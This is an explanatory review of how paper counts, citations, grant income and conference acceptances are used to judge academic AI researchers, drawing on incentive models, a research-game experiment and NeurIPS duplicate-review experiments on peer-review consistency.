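# Quantity targets and research quality in academic AI: the evidence on metrics, funding, partnerships and junior careers

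## How papers, grants and partnerships became measures of AI researchers

A quantity target rewards a researcher or institution for reaching a set number, such as a number of papers or citations or an amount of grant money. Academics who work on artificial intelligence (AI) face such targets, written or unwritten, whenever they apply for a job, a promotion or a grant. Critics argue that the targets make research worse and do the most harm to people with the least secure jobs. Defenders reply that counts are inexpensive to collect, open to inspection and harder to distort than a senior professor's private opinion. This debate is an old one across the sciences, but AI has its own publishing habits, which affect what can be counted.

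### From doctorate to permanent post

An academic career usually starts with a doctorate, several years of supervised research that end in a thesis. Some graduates then take a postdoctoral post, a temporary research job in a senior academic's group. In the North American system, the next step is an assistant professorship, which is a long probationary post. After some years the university decides whether to grant tenure, a permanent post, and those who don't get it normally have to leave. Titles and timings differ elsewhere, but temporary jobs followed by one high-stakes decision are common. "Early-career researcher" covers doctoral students, postdocs and academics without a permanent post.

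Computing researchers now tend to spend longer in temporary posts before becoming faculty. In *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers*, Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) report that 33% of new assistant professors in 2024 had done a postdoc, up from 15% in 2018, while the share who came straight from a doctorate fell from 38% to 30%. They wrote for the Computing Research Association, which represents nearly 300 North American departments, laboratories and companies, and they attribute the change partly to tight budgets and a shortage of faculty posts. The figures cover all of computing, not only AI.

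At each stage, a committee compares candidates using their CVs, publication lists and letters from outside experts. Few committee members work in the candidate's subfield, and at the tenure stage some may come from other disciplines, so committees rely heavily on the publication list.

In most sciences the entries that matter on that list are journal articles, but in computing they are papers at conferences, which run their own peer review and publish what they accept. Computer scientists have had to explain this to their universities for decades. In a 1999 memo, *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, the Computing Research Association objected to committees that counted journal articles against a threshold when the field preferred conferences. Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025), in *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*, call peer-reviewed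 conferences the primary venue, on par with journals or preferred to them. Under the *CS Department Tenure Guidelines* at Swarthmore, an American college, the department gives this document to the college-wide tenure committee along with a candidate's file.

The three conferences that count most in machine learning are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The field also has respected journals, which review papers all year round. NeurIPS (2026) gave 88 journal papers a place at its 2026 meeting, while its main track had accepted more than 5,000 papers a year earlier. This comparison gives only a rough sense of the proportions, since many journal papers are never presented at NeurIPS. Conferences appeal to researchers partly because they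 are faster. Amato and colleagues note that journal-style review can take longer and leave authors fewer chances to revise and resubmit quickly.

### A conference cycle

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* required authors to register an abstract by 4 May 2026 and upload the full paper by 6 May. According to the conference's handbook for authors and reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026), the main text can run to nine pages, and review is double-blind, meaning authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. Reviewers write assessments and give scores. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, then tells the authors which objections matter most. The authors reply in writing but cannot revise the paper at that stage. Reviewers and chairs discuss the reply, and the chairs decide. Authors learned the outcome on 24 September, 141 days after the full-paper deadline.

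The NeurIPS main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, or 24.52%, according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

Authors rarely abandon a rejected paper. The top conferences forbid authors to submit the same paper to two venues at once, but allow them to submit it to one after another. In 2026, NeurIPS sent out its decisions on 24 September, and the ICLR paper deadline was the next day. An author rejected by NeurIPS could submit the same paper to ICLR if they had registered an abstract by 18 September. ICLR plans to announce its decisions on 16 December and tells authors that they may submit a rejected paper elsewhere, "modified or not". A paper rejected by both conferences has spent more than seven months under review, and two sets of volunteers have read it.

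Another round of submission is an annoyance for a professor with a permanent post, but it can keep a paper off the CV of a doctoral student whose funding runs out in the spring. The conference calendar also encourages tactics such as "thin slicing", submitting several very similar papers in the hope that one gets in, which NeurIPS explicitly bans.

### Numbers made out of papers

The simplest way to measure a researcher's output is to count their papers. The best-known attempt at a better measure is the h-index, which the physicist Hirsch proposed in 2005 in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*. A researcher has index h if h of their papers have at least h citations each and the rest have no more than h. Someone with five papers cited 50, 20, 4, 3 and 1 times has an h-index of 3, while someone with a single paper cited ten thousand times has an h-index of 1.

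Hirsch wanted to reward sustained work over both sheer output and one lucky hit. A simple model in the same article shows how far that succeeds. Suppose a researcher publishes p papers a year, and each paper gains c citations in every later year. After n years the papers that count towards the index are the older ones, say those from the first y years. There are p × y of them, and the newest has had n − y years to collect (n − y) × c citations. At the threshold both quantities equal h, and solving the two equations gives

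h = n × cp / (c + p).

A researcher who publishes four papers a year, each cited four times a year, has an h-index of 20 after ten years. Splitting every paper in two would raise this to about 27 if later authors cited both halves, so that each half still received four citations a year. If the citations were instead divided equally between the halves, the h-index would fall to 16. Splitting papers therefore lowers the h-index only when later authors don't cite both halves.

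In the article that defined the h-index, Hirsch also suggested thresholds for physicists of about 10 to 12 for tenure at a major American research university and about 18 for a full professorship, "with large error bars". Hirsch warned that any single number gives only a rough picture, and that the index undervalues people with a few landmark papers and overrates those with many co-authors. Hirsch added that committees should remember this when they make or end someone's career.

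Computer science departments are also ranked by their papers. CSRankings, a public website, counts papers at selected top conferences. *US News and World Report*, whose rankings carry more weight with the public, instead surveys department heads and directors of graduate studies about reputation. *A few thoughts on CSRankings.org* (2017), a post on a cryptography blog, describes how CSRankings scores departments within a subfield. Each paper at a listed conference earns one point, split equally among its authors, and papers elsewhere earn nothing. A department's score is the sum of its members' points. This division of credit, called fractional counting, removes the incentive to add idle co-authors. But because the score is a sum, a department can rise in the rankings by hiring one more person who publishes a great deal.

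The people behind CSRankings defend its method by arguing that academics already aim for the venues it counts and that the ranking is hard to game. Fournier-Viger, in *Some shortcomings of CSRankings*, complains that the site ignores journal papers, which several countries value more than conference papers.

Grant income became a measure for a similar reason. A grant shows that a funder's panel preferred one proposal to its rivals, so a university that judges researchers by grant income is relying on the panel's judgement, and it also receives the money. Some universities set a sum that each academic should bring in. Industry partnerships play a similar role. Amato and colleagues describe company grants and gifts as a source of both "validation and research support", and partners can also offer data and tools that a university lacks. Income is an awkward measure, though, because it reflects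 what research costs. Amato and colleagues point out that one successful computing researcher may run a group of one or two students and another a group of more than ten, with very different funding needs.

### Why anyone counts

Hiring committees, university managers, government ministries, funding agencies and companies that recruit doctoral graduates have to choose between people whose work they cannot read, either because they lack the training or because there is too much of it. The organisers of ICLR, explaining their rules for the 2027 conference, observe that the true impact of research often takes years to become visible, but institutions must allocate jobs, tenure, grants and computing power in the meantime. Acceptance at a selective conference gives them a provisional signal that someone competent has assessed the work.

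Amato and colleagues accept that the signal is worth something, but they note that weak papers get into strong venues and strong papers turn up in weak ones. They argue that output has grown so much that even a candidate's peers may be unable to evaluate all of it, so evaluators fall back on counting. They suggest, without testing the claim, that counting may in turn feed abuses such as fake journals, plagiarism, rings of reviewers who favour one another's papers, and slight results that authors publish to raise their count. They also see that other counts would not solve the problem, since people can download a piece of software in huge numbers although it contains no significant new idea.

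The field already knew this. The Computing Community Consortium publicised an earlier memo from the Computing Research Association, based on interviews with more than 75 heads of academic and industry units, which urged evaluators to look at a small number of strong contributions. The 2025 guidance gives much the same advice, and the 1999 memo had already criticised thresholds. Evaluators probably have reasons to keep counting papers, since they have now received such advice three times in a quarter of a century. An expert needs days to read a candidate's five best papers properly, whereas counting papers takes a minute and gives a result that is easy to defend to a disappointed rival.

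### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The standard objection to such measures comes from monetary policy. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who used it in a 1997 article about the auditing of British universities. The American psychologist Donald Campbell independently arrived at a related idea. He argued in 1976 that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor.

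Goodhart's and Campbell's laws overlap, but they predict slightly different damage. Suppose a department notices that its best researchers publish about four papers a year and makes that number a condition of promotion. A researcher with one thorough study now divides it into four thin papers. The count no longer separates strong researchers from weak ones, as Goodhart's law predicts, and readers get four thin papers instead of one good one, as Campbell's law predicts.

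Both laws are adages that don't specify how large the effect is or when it fails to appear. If the easiest way to hit a target is to do the work it stands for, the target may do no harm and could even do some good. The defence of CSRankings is essentially this argument, since it assumes that acceptance at a top conference is too hard to win with poor work. Whether that is true is an empirical question that depends on how well reviewers can tell good papers from bad and on what researchers do under pressure.

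### Three claims in one

The complaint that quantity targets damage AI research bundles together three claims:

1. Targets change what researchers do. They write more papers, or thinner or safer ones, than they otherwise would.
2. The change lowers the quality of research.
3. Early-career researchers bear more of the cost than their seniors.

A rise in paper counts is not by itself evidence that targets caused it, because counts can also rise when more people enter the field or the work gets faster. In its 2027 call for papers, ICLR tells veteran authors that they can perhaps now finish in half the time the sort of project they would have submitted five years ago, and asks them for "slow science" instead. But the organisers also write that competition for jobs pushes newcomers and many established researchers to use AI tools to produce far more papers than reviewers can handle. They see the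 submissions, so their opinion deserves some weight, but it is an opinion about researchers' motives.

More output does not have to mean worse output. A target might lead researchers to publish finished work that they would otherwise have left unpublished. Or the average paper might get worse while the number of good papers rises, which would help readers who can find the good ones but hurt the rest.

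Targets can also change a field through selection, even if no researcher changes how they work. If committees keep the people with long publication lists and let the others go, fast publishers will gradually fill the permanent posts. This selection falls almost entirely on people who do not yet have a permanent post. A survey asking professors whether they cut corners would not detect it.

### Four senses of quality

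"Quality" needs the same unpacking, because a paper can do well in one sense and badly in another.

Correctness means that the evidence in the paper supports its claims. Reproducibility means that another team with the same methods and materials gets the same result. Novelty means that experts learn something new from the paper. Usefulness means that later researchers build on it.

If test questions slip into a model's training data, for instance, anyone who reruns the developers' code will get the same high score, so the result is reproducible but still wrong about what the model can do. A proof can be correct but useless because nobody is interested in the setting it covers. A new dataset may contain no original idea and still support a hundred later papers. A striking new method may inspire much later work even though the experiments in the original paper do not hold up.

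The NeurIPS review form asks for separate marks from 1 to 4 for quality (meaning technical soundness), clarity, significance and originality. The ICLR organisers reduce the reviewer's job to judging correctness and significance. They call correctness mostly objective, though sometimes very laborious to check, and significance entirely subjective. The NeurIPS form has no separate mark for reproducibility, which is covered in the guidance on clarity and on the overall score. Reviewers don't have to open the supplementary material, where authors can put their code.

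Counts of acceptances and citations capture only part of a paper's quality. An acceptance reflects a few reviewers' combined view, formed on a deadline, of whether the paper is sound and interesting. Citations track usefulness at best, and only after some years. Neither shows whether anyone has successfully repeated the experiment. So if citations per paper fell after a university introduced a target, that would be some evidence that the papers had become less useful, but it wouldn't show whether they had become less correct.

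## Mathematical models of researchers rewarded for quantity

Economists and evolutionary theorists have built models in which a quantity target changes how researchers work, or who stays in research, and published work gets worse as a result. They make assumptions about what researchers want and what earns them a career, then work out the consequences with algebra or a computer simulation. If the decline in quality follows from the assumptions, the mechanism is possible, but the model does not measure how large the effect is in a real field. None of the parameters in these models come from measurements of AI researchers. Each model is useful for showing which assumption the decline depends on.

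### When only one task is measurable

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Their leading example was a dispute over paying schoolteachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill whatever the tests covered and neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

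In the simplest version, a worker divides their time between two tasks, and how burdensome the work is depends only on the total hours, not on how they are divided. The employer pays a bonus only for the first task, because nobody can measure the second. Since only the first task earns the worker extra money, the worker spends every hour on it, even if the bonus is small.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like their work up to a point, so a worker on a fixed wage will work up to that point. Having no financial reason to prefer either task, the worker will divide the hours as the employer asks. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best linear contract (a base wage plus a bonus proportional to measured performance) has a bonus of zero. This is true even if the worker doesn't mind risk, whereas older theory explained weak bonuses by workers' dislike of uncertain pay.

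The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider tasks where effort on one makes the other easier, and there the best bonus is larger. Research includes both cases. Writing a fourth thin paper takes time from a difficult proof, but building good experimental software for one paper can make the next one quicker and more reliable. An employer can also keep the bonus if it has another check on quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that manufacturers who pay by the piece often inspect the pieces carefully. In academia, peer reviewers inspect the papers.

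A hypothetical researcher has twelve months to write papers. A quick paper takes two months and has a 25% chance of acceptance, about the overall rate at NeurIPS in 2025. A careful paper takes eight months and has a 70% chance. The researcher can write six quick papers, or one careful paper and two quick ones.

Six quick papers yield 1.5 acceptances on average, while the mixed plan of one careful paper and two quick ones yields 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. A reward per paper therefore favours the quick plan, although reviewers are nearly three times as likely to accept the careful paper as a quick one. Even guaranteed acceptance of the careful paper would only produce a tie, because it replaces four quick papers that would together average one acceptance.

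The careful paper would be the better choice if reviewers were more discerning and accepted fewer than 17.5% of quick papers. Resubmission favors quick papers. Suppose researchers can send a rejected paper to a second conference whose decision is independent of the first, an assumption that exaggerates the randomness experiments have found in peer review. A quick paper's chance of acceptance then rises to 44% and the careful paper's to 91%, so four quick papers bring 1.75 acceptances on average, against 0.91 for the careful paper.

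The better plan also depends on the target. A researcher who needs one acceptance, with no resubmission, has nearly the same chance under the quick plan (82%) as under the mixed plan (83%). For two acceptances, the chances are 47% and 33%. On these numbers, a department that raises its requirement from one paper to two would lead a researcher who was indifferent between the plans to choose the quick one.

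### False findings without cheating

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, showed that quality can fall even if no researcher is calculating, as the one in that example is. They simulated 100 laboratories whose members are honest and never change their methods to get ahead. Methods change across the field only because new laboratories copy successful ones, much as a professor's students carry the professor's habits into their own groups.

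Each laboratory tests hypotheses, and one in ten of the new hypotheses is true. Two numbers describe its methods. Power, W, is the probability that the laboratory detects an effect that really exists. Effort, e, runs from 1 to 100 and stands for all the care that stops a laboratory from seeing effects that aren't there. Together they determine the false-positive rate, the probability that a test of a false hypothesis comes out positive:

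false-positive rate = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

With power at 0.8 and effort at 75, the denominator is 1 + 0.2 × 75 = 16, so the rate is 0.8 / 16, or 5%. If effort drops to 15, the denominator is 4 and the rate is 20%. At the minimum effort of 1, the rate is 67%.

Care takes time. At each step of the simulation a laboratory starts a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e), which comes to about 62% at an effort of 75 and 100% at an effort of 1. Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. These rules give the following averages for one laboratory over 100 steps, if it does no replications:

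| Effort | False-positive rate | Studies | True findings published | False findings published | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 62 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 76 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 100 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

The least careful laboratory publishes nearly nine times as much as the most careful one. It also publishes more true findings, because it runs more studies and its statistical power stays at 0.8. A field of such laboratories would publish more true findings, but readers would have little chance of telling them from the false ones.

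At the end of each step, the program draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws another ten and copies the one with the most accumulated rewards, which come mainly from publications. The new laboratory inherits its parent's effort, with a small random change in about one of every hundred copies. Smaldino and McElreath averaged the results of 50 runs of a million steps each, and found that effort fell and false findings came to dominate the literature.

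The decline does not depend on copying only the most productive laboratory in each draw. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, used a related model that gave every laboratory a chance of being copied in proportion to its number of papers, and found only slightly weaker effects.

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, replication slowed the collapse of effort but did not prevent it. Replication, in which a laboratory repeats an earlier study, should help because a false finding will usually fail the second time. The model made all replications publishable, valued each at half a novel paper, and penalised a laboratory by 100 times the value of a paper whenever one of its findings failed to replicate. Effort still declined when half of all studies had to be replications, though more slowly.

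To find out why, they switched off the copying and compared laboratories with efforts of 75 and 15. With enough replication, the careful laboratories could do better on average, but some careless ones escaped detection by luck and had the highest scores of all. A system that promotes only the few at the very top, as when many applicants compete for one permanent post, will therefore keep promoting carelessness even when the typical laboratory would do better by being careful.

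*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports a replication of the simulation. A programmer rebuilt it from the published description before looking at the original code, and the original authors joined only later. The main results matched. One result did not, because a coding error, unnoticed for six years, had stopped laboratories from acting on their inherited tendency to replicate. With the error corrected, replications grew to nearly all of the research after about 730,000 steps, because a sloppy replication was sure to be published. Then effort fell so far that sloppy new "discoveries" were rewarded more, and replication declined again. The false-positive rate ended at 0.67, the value that the formula gives for minimum effort. The original conclusion holds, but replication at first helped to drive effort down.

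Smaldino and McElreath say that their interpretation requires publication counts to dominate careers. It also requires that negative results are harder to publish, that lower effort raises output, or both. They accept that the importance of a topic, the quality of the work and the esteem of colleagues also matter, and that in some fields these may be enough to maintain standards.

Their own data give the model only modest support. They collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers published between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect small effects was 0.24 and showed no trend. Power therefore failed to improve despite decades of advice to run larger studies, but it did not fall steeply as it does in the simulation.

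These models don't apply directly to machine learning. A typical machine learning paper reports that a new method beats older ones on a benchmark (a standard test), and doesn't test a hypothesis as a psychologist would. The nearest equivalent of a false positive is a method that wins because researchers tuned it harder than its rivals or reported a lucky run. If such papers are quicker to produce and reviewers can't tell them apart from real advances, the same selection could occur.

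### Rewards for novelty and for being first

Committees seldom reward quantity alone. Higginson and Munafò (2016), in *Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions*, modelled a researcher who earns extra credit for new findings and plans accordingly. The researcher divides a fixed total of 2,000 data points between exploratory studies, which look for new effects, and confirmatory studies, which check earlier findings, and also chooses how large to make each exploratory study. In the model, journals publish an exploratory study only if its result is statistically significant, but they often publish a large confirmatory study whatever its result.

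The career value of a publication record is

b × (novel papers) + 1 − exp(−d × (all papers)).

Higginson and Munafò represent current incentives by a large bonus for novelty, b = 0.09, and a rapid fall in the value of additional papers, d = 0.9. This value of d reflects assessments such as Britain's Research Excellence Framework, which at the time judged researchers on four outputs each. For someone who already has four papers, a fifth adds 0.016 if it confirms an old finding and 0.106 if it is novel, so that researcher gains little by checking other people's work.

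In Higginson and Munafò's model, a researcher rewarded for quantity does best by running many small exploratory studies with a power of about 15%. Over the range of values they took from the scientific literature, mostly on biomedicine and psychology, the best power for the researcher's career lies between 10% and 40%, and about half of the published findings are wrong. These results depend heavily on the assumption that a false finding advances a career as much as a true one. If false positives brought no career benefit, the best sample size would be four times as large.

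Higginson and Munafò then change the incentives by setting b to 0.055 and d to 0.55, so that a fifth paper adds 0.047 if it is confirmatory and 0.102 if it is novel. The researcher now does some of each. Power rises only to about 20%, so this reform changes the mix of studies more than their quality.

One of their recommendations, that committees should count more of a person's output, seems to conflict with the Computing Research Association's advice to judge people on a few strong contributions. In the model, a short list does harm because its papers get credit for novelty whether or not they are right. The two recommendations are therefore compatible if evaluators read the few papers closely enough to reject the wrong ones, rather than merely noting where they appeared.

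Stricter journals also help, up to a point. Higginson and Munafò measure scientific value by multiplying the number of novel papers, the number of confirmatory papers and the share of all papers that are correct. In their model, requiring larger samples or stronger statistical evidence raises this value at first, but very strict requirements lower it again because almost nobody can publish anything new. Authors may also learn to satisfy a standard without gaining the quality it was supposed to ensure. In *Is scientific reform an unwinnable arms race?*, Munafò and Davey Smith (2026) argue that researchers have often used methods designed to improve research simply to publish more, citing their own field of epidemiology as an example.

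Scientists also get most of the credit for a discovery if they publish it first. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science but reforms can help*, simulated scientists who use different sample sizes. Larger samples give better evidence but take longer to collect, which gives a rival more time to "scoop" the project by publishing first. In the model, later generations imitate the successful scientists.

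According to *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, a post about the paper on a Springer Nature site, rewarding scientists for publishing first pushes sample sizes down, and fiercer competition makes this worse. "Scoop protection", under which a journal will publish a finding that someone else has already published, reduces the incentive to rush. Adding a fixed amount of work to the start of every study also helps, for example by requiring scientists to register their plans in advance, because someone running many small studies has to do that work more often than someone running a single large one.

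A third reform, larger rewards for negative results, lowered research quality in the simulation. Many reformers want journals to publish and reward these results so that researchers don't have to search for positive ones. But the simulated reward did not depend on a study's power. Tiny studies usually find nothing and take little effort to run, so scientists could succeed by publishing many uninformative negative results. The reform needs some check on quality to work. This also fits Smaldino and McElreath's two conditions, because rewarding negative results removes the bias against them, but less careful work is still faster.

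One reviewer of the paper thought its main results were "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model". That is a fair description of most of this literature, but results that follow from a model's assumptions can still be informative. Few people would have guessed the result about negative findings in advance, even though it follows directly from how the simulation assigns rewards.

### Authors and reviewers who adapt to each other

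In the models described so far, journals and reviewers apply the same rules however many papers authors submit. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) lets reviewers adapt as well as authors. The paper is about AI research, where software can now write whole papers and reviews, but the authors and reviewers in its model could equally be people working without such software.

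Authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, which they plan around what reviewers tend to reward, and exploratory research, which may not win recognition. Reviewers choose between superficial checking, which relies on things like polish, familiarity or an automated score, and careful checking of the claims that matter. Let x be the share of authors who choose acceptance-oriented work and y the share of reviews that are superficial. Two equations give the payoff from the easier option, relative to the harder one:

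author's gain from acceptance-oriented work = α + βy

reviewer's gain from superficial checking = γ + κx

The term α is an author's gain from choosing acceptance-oriented over exploratory work when every review is careful. It is the effort saved plus the value of any difference in the chance of acceptance, so it is negative if careful reviewers favour exploratory work strongly enough. The term β is how much this gain grows as superficial reviewing spreads. For reviewers, γ is the gain from superficial rather than careful checking when no author does acceptance-oriented work, and κ reflects the extra time careful checking takes as acceptance-oriented papers accumulate. Over time, authors and reviewers move towards whichever option gives them the larger gain.

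With α = −1, β = 2, γ = −1 and κ = 2.5, authors prefer acceptance-oriented work when −1 + 2y > 0, meaning more than half of reviews are superficial. Reviewers prefer superficial checking when −1 + 2.5x > 0, meaning more than 40% of authors do acceptance-oriented work.

If a community starts with 30% of authors and 30% of reviews in the easier category, the author's gain is −0.4 and the reviewer's is −0.25, so both shares shrink towards zero. If it starts with 60% of authors and 70% of reviews under the same rules, the gains are 0.4 and 0.5, and both shares grow until nearly everyone takes the easier option. In the second community, an author who switches to exploratory work meets mostly superficial reviewers, and a reviewer who starts checking carefully still faces the same pile of papers, so neither has a reason to change first.

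A conference could try to escape by paying reviewers for careful work. In this example, a permanent payment worth more than γ + κ = 1.5 would always succeed. A permanent programme in which outside experts carefully assessed more than half of all papers would also always succeed, provided that the experts were not from the same pool of volunteers. But money for such schemes tends to run out, and the outcome then depends on how far the community has moved by then.

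Suppose that 60% of authors are still doing acceptance-oriented work when the payment stops. Reviewers again gain 0.5 from superficial checking, so they start to return to it. Authors still face mostly careful reviewers, so they keep moving towards exploratory work. The reform lasts if the share of acceptance-oriented authors falls below 40% before the share of superficial reviews rises above half. Liu and colleagues derive an exact boundary between lasting recovery and relapse. In this example, if both groups adjust at the same speed, the boundary is at about 29% superficial reviews. Recovery therefore lasts if the payment ends when 20% of reviews are superficial, but not if it ends at 35%. If 80% of authors were still doing acceptance-oriented work, the boundary would be about 11%.

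If this model is right, a fixed two-year trial is therefore the wrong design, because the sponsor should stop when behaviour has changed enough, not on a set date. Liu and colleagues use different illustrative values, with tipping points at a quarter of reviews and half of authors. Starting from 80% on both sides, their reviewer payment had a lasting effect only if it continued for at least 43 units of model time, and nobody knows how many conference cycles that would be.

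The trap exists only because each group's bad habit makes the other's more rewarding, which requires both β and κ to be positive and large enough. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that makes these links plausible, such as fabricated papers that fooled automated reviewers, but they don't estimate either number. If conferences recruited reviewers as fast as submissions grew, or if software made claims easier to check, κ could be zero and the trap would disappear. The extra burden might also be smaller than it looks, since some evidence suggests that output per researcher has not risen.

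The model also assumes the loss of quality. Liu and colleagues suppose that an accepted exploratory paper is worth 1 unit to science and an acceptance-oriented one 0.6. A community that falls into the trap then accepts as many papers as before but gets 40% less value from them, and this loss would not show in its publication statistics. If acceptance-oriented papers were worth 1.2 units, the same shift would increase the value of the community's research.

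Liu and colleagues also let acceptance-oriented authors submit twice as many papers as exploratory ones. Acceptance-oriented work then brings a greater reward even when every review is careful, for the same reason that six quick papers beat the mixed plan, and the careful community breaks down without any initial decline in reviewing. The value of accepted work per researcher rises from 0.65 to 0.78, because two papers worth 0.6 each outweigh one worth 1. These figures don't count the time spent reviewing twice as many papers.

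## Experiments on competition and on chance in peer review

Simulated researchers cut corners because a programmer has built in a reward for doing so. Experiments can test whether real people respond to such rewards in the same way. They can also measure how well reviewers tell good papers from weak ones, which is set by assumption in the models.

### A research game with a rival

In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (2019), Tiokhin and Derex paid 260 Arizona State University students to play a computer game. Players saw a grid of 25 black tiles and had to guess whether it contained more yellow or blue ones. They could reveal the colour of one tile a second by clicking on it. They could guess whenever they liked, and then they moved on to a new grid. The tiles represent data. Tiokhin and Derex calculated that a player who has revealed seven tiles, six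 of them yellow, has an 88% chance of being right about yellow. Revealing more tiles would raise that chance but leave less time for other grids.

Some players had no rival. They played for 20 minutes, earning 15 cents for each correct guess and losing 15 cents for each wrong one. Others played the same grids against the recorded performance of an earlier player. If the earlier player had already guessed a grid correctly, a later guess neither earned nor lost anything, which corresponds to being scooped in research.

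Players with a rival turned over about 3.7 fewer tiles per grid (95% interval 2.4 to 5.0), and their guesses were correct about 7 percentage points less often. They turned over fewer tiles even though a wrong guess lost them as much as a correct one earned, a harsher penalty than most researchers face for publishing a wrong paper.

To test whether competition makes people work harder, as its defenders would expect, Tiokhin and Derex had half of the players solve an arithmetic problem before each click. These players could beat a rival by calculating faster instead of gathering less information. Competition made no detectable difference to their speed, but those with a rival turned over about 3.1 fewer tiles than those without, and their accuracy was lower by the same 7 points. Earlier experiments had found that competition speeds up arithmetic. Tiokhin and Derex cautiously suggest that their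 players did not speed up because guessing early took less effort than calculating faster.

The journal approved the hypotheses and the analysis before the main experiment began, so the two researchers could not choose a flattering analysis afterwards. Players were not assigned at random to compete. They faced a rival if an earlier player was available to compete against, though it is hard to see why that would have made anyone hastier. A more important limit is that players without a rival also earned money for each correct guess, so neither group worked for a fixed wage. The experiment isolates the effect of rewarding people for being first, but it can't show whether a quantity target makes people more careless than a fixed wage would.

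No direct replication seems to have appeared, but the result fits earlier work. *Rivals in the dark*, by Phillips, Hertwig and colleagues, introduced a game in which people sample uncertain options while a rival may take the better one. Players cut their search to almost nothing.

The students could earn at most $10 on top of a $5 fee. Their grids were independent of one another, whereas a researcher who gets one problem wrong may get stuck on the next. They also couldn't leave a crowded problem for a less crowded one, as a scientist can. A doctoral student makes such choices over several years, with a reputation and a job at stake, which could make the student more cautious or more hasty.

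### Two committees for the same paper

As programme chairs of NeurIPS in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. They look back at this experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The NeurIPS chairs repeated it in 2021 with more papers, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. The 2021 committees did not know that a second copy of a paper existed.

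| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Share of rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The 23% and the 50.6% both describe the 203 papers on which the two committees disagreed. The first is their share of all 882 papers, and the second is their share of the 401 acceptances that the committees gave between them. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on about 35% of papers and rejected 77% of each other's choices. The real committees did better, but were closer to random choice than to perfect agreement.

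The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee picked 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary.

When the two committees disagreed on a paper, they also showed its chairs what the other committee had written. In 48% of responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, the chair thought the other committee had been right. Some committees had missed a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other committee had found.

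The 2014 sample was small, so the true share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept could have been anywhere from about 38% to just over 60%. The 2021 result is more precise but may exaggerate the disagreement, because some authors concentrated on answering the friendlier set of reviews. In 50 cases they replied to only one committee.

There seems to have been no third experiment. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) calls the 2014 and 2021 experiments the only direct measurements of disagreement between committees, and estimates the disagreement at ICLR from public scores. Huang fitted a statistical model to nine years of reviews and simulated two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend between 2017 and 2025. These figures may be somewhat low, because when Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment,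 it gave less disagreement than the real committees had shown.

Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, did find a decline, using the scores that reviewers gave before discussion. When they simulated rerunning the conference with fresh reviewers, 56% of the accepted papers got in again in 2023 but only 47% in 2027. Most of the drop in the last year came from fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale. The two findings are compatible because Huang's data contain only the scores after discussion, and Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in those.

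Discussion makes reviewers of the same paper agree more, but it may not improve the decision. In the 2021 experiment, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. Software could probably produce more agreement. *APRES* (2026), a project on automated paper revision, ran a similar test with language models as reviewers and reports that they disagreed less than human committees had. But as Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that accepted papers by their number of references would also agree with each other.

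### Why several submissions can beat one polished paper

Suppose an author sends a rejected paper, unchanged, to a similar conference. In the 2021 experiment a committee accepted 22.7% of papers on average, and accepted 14.9% of those that the other committee had rejected. The author's chance of at least one acceptance therefore rises from 22.7% to

0.227 + 0.773 × 0.149 = 34.2%.

This is half as much again, for almost no work.

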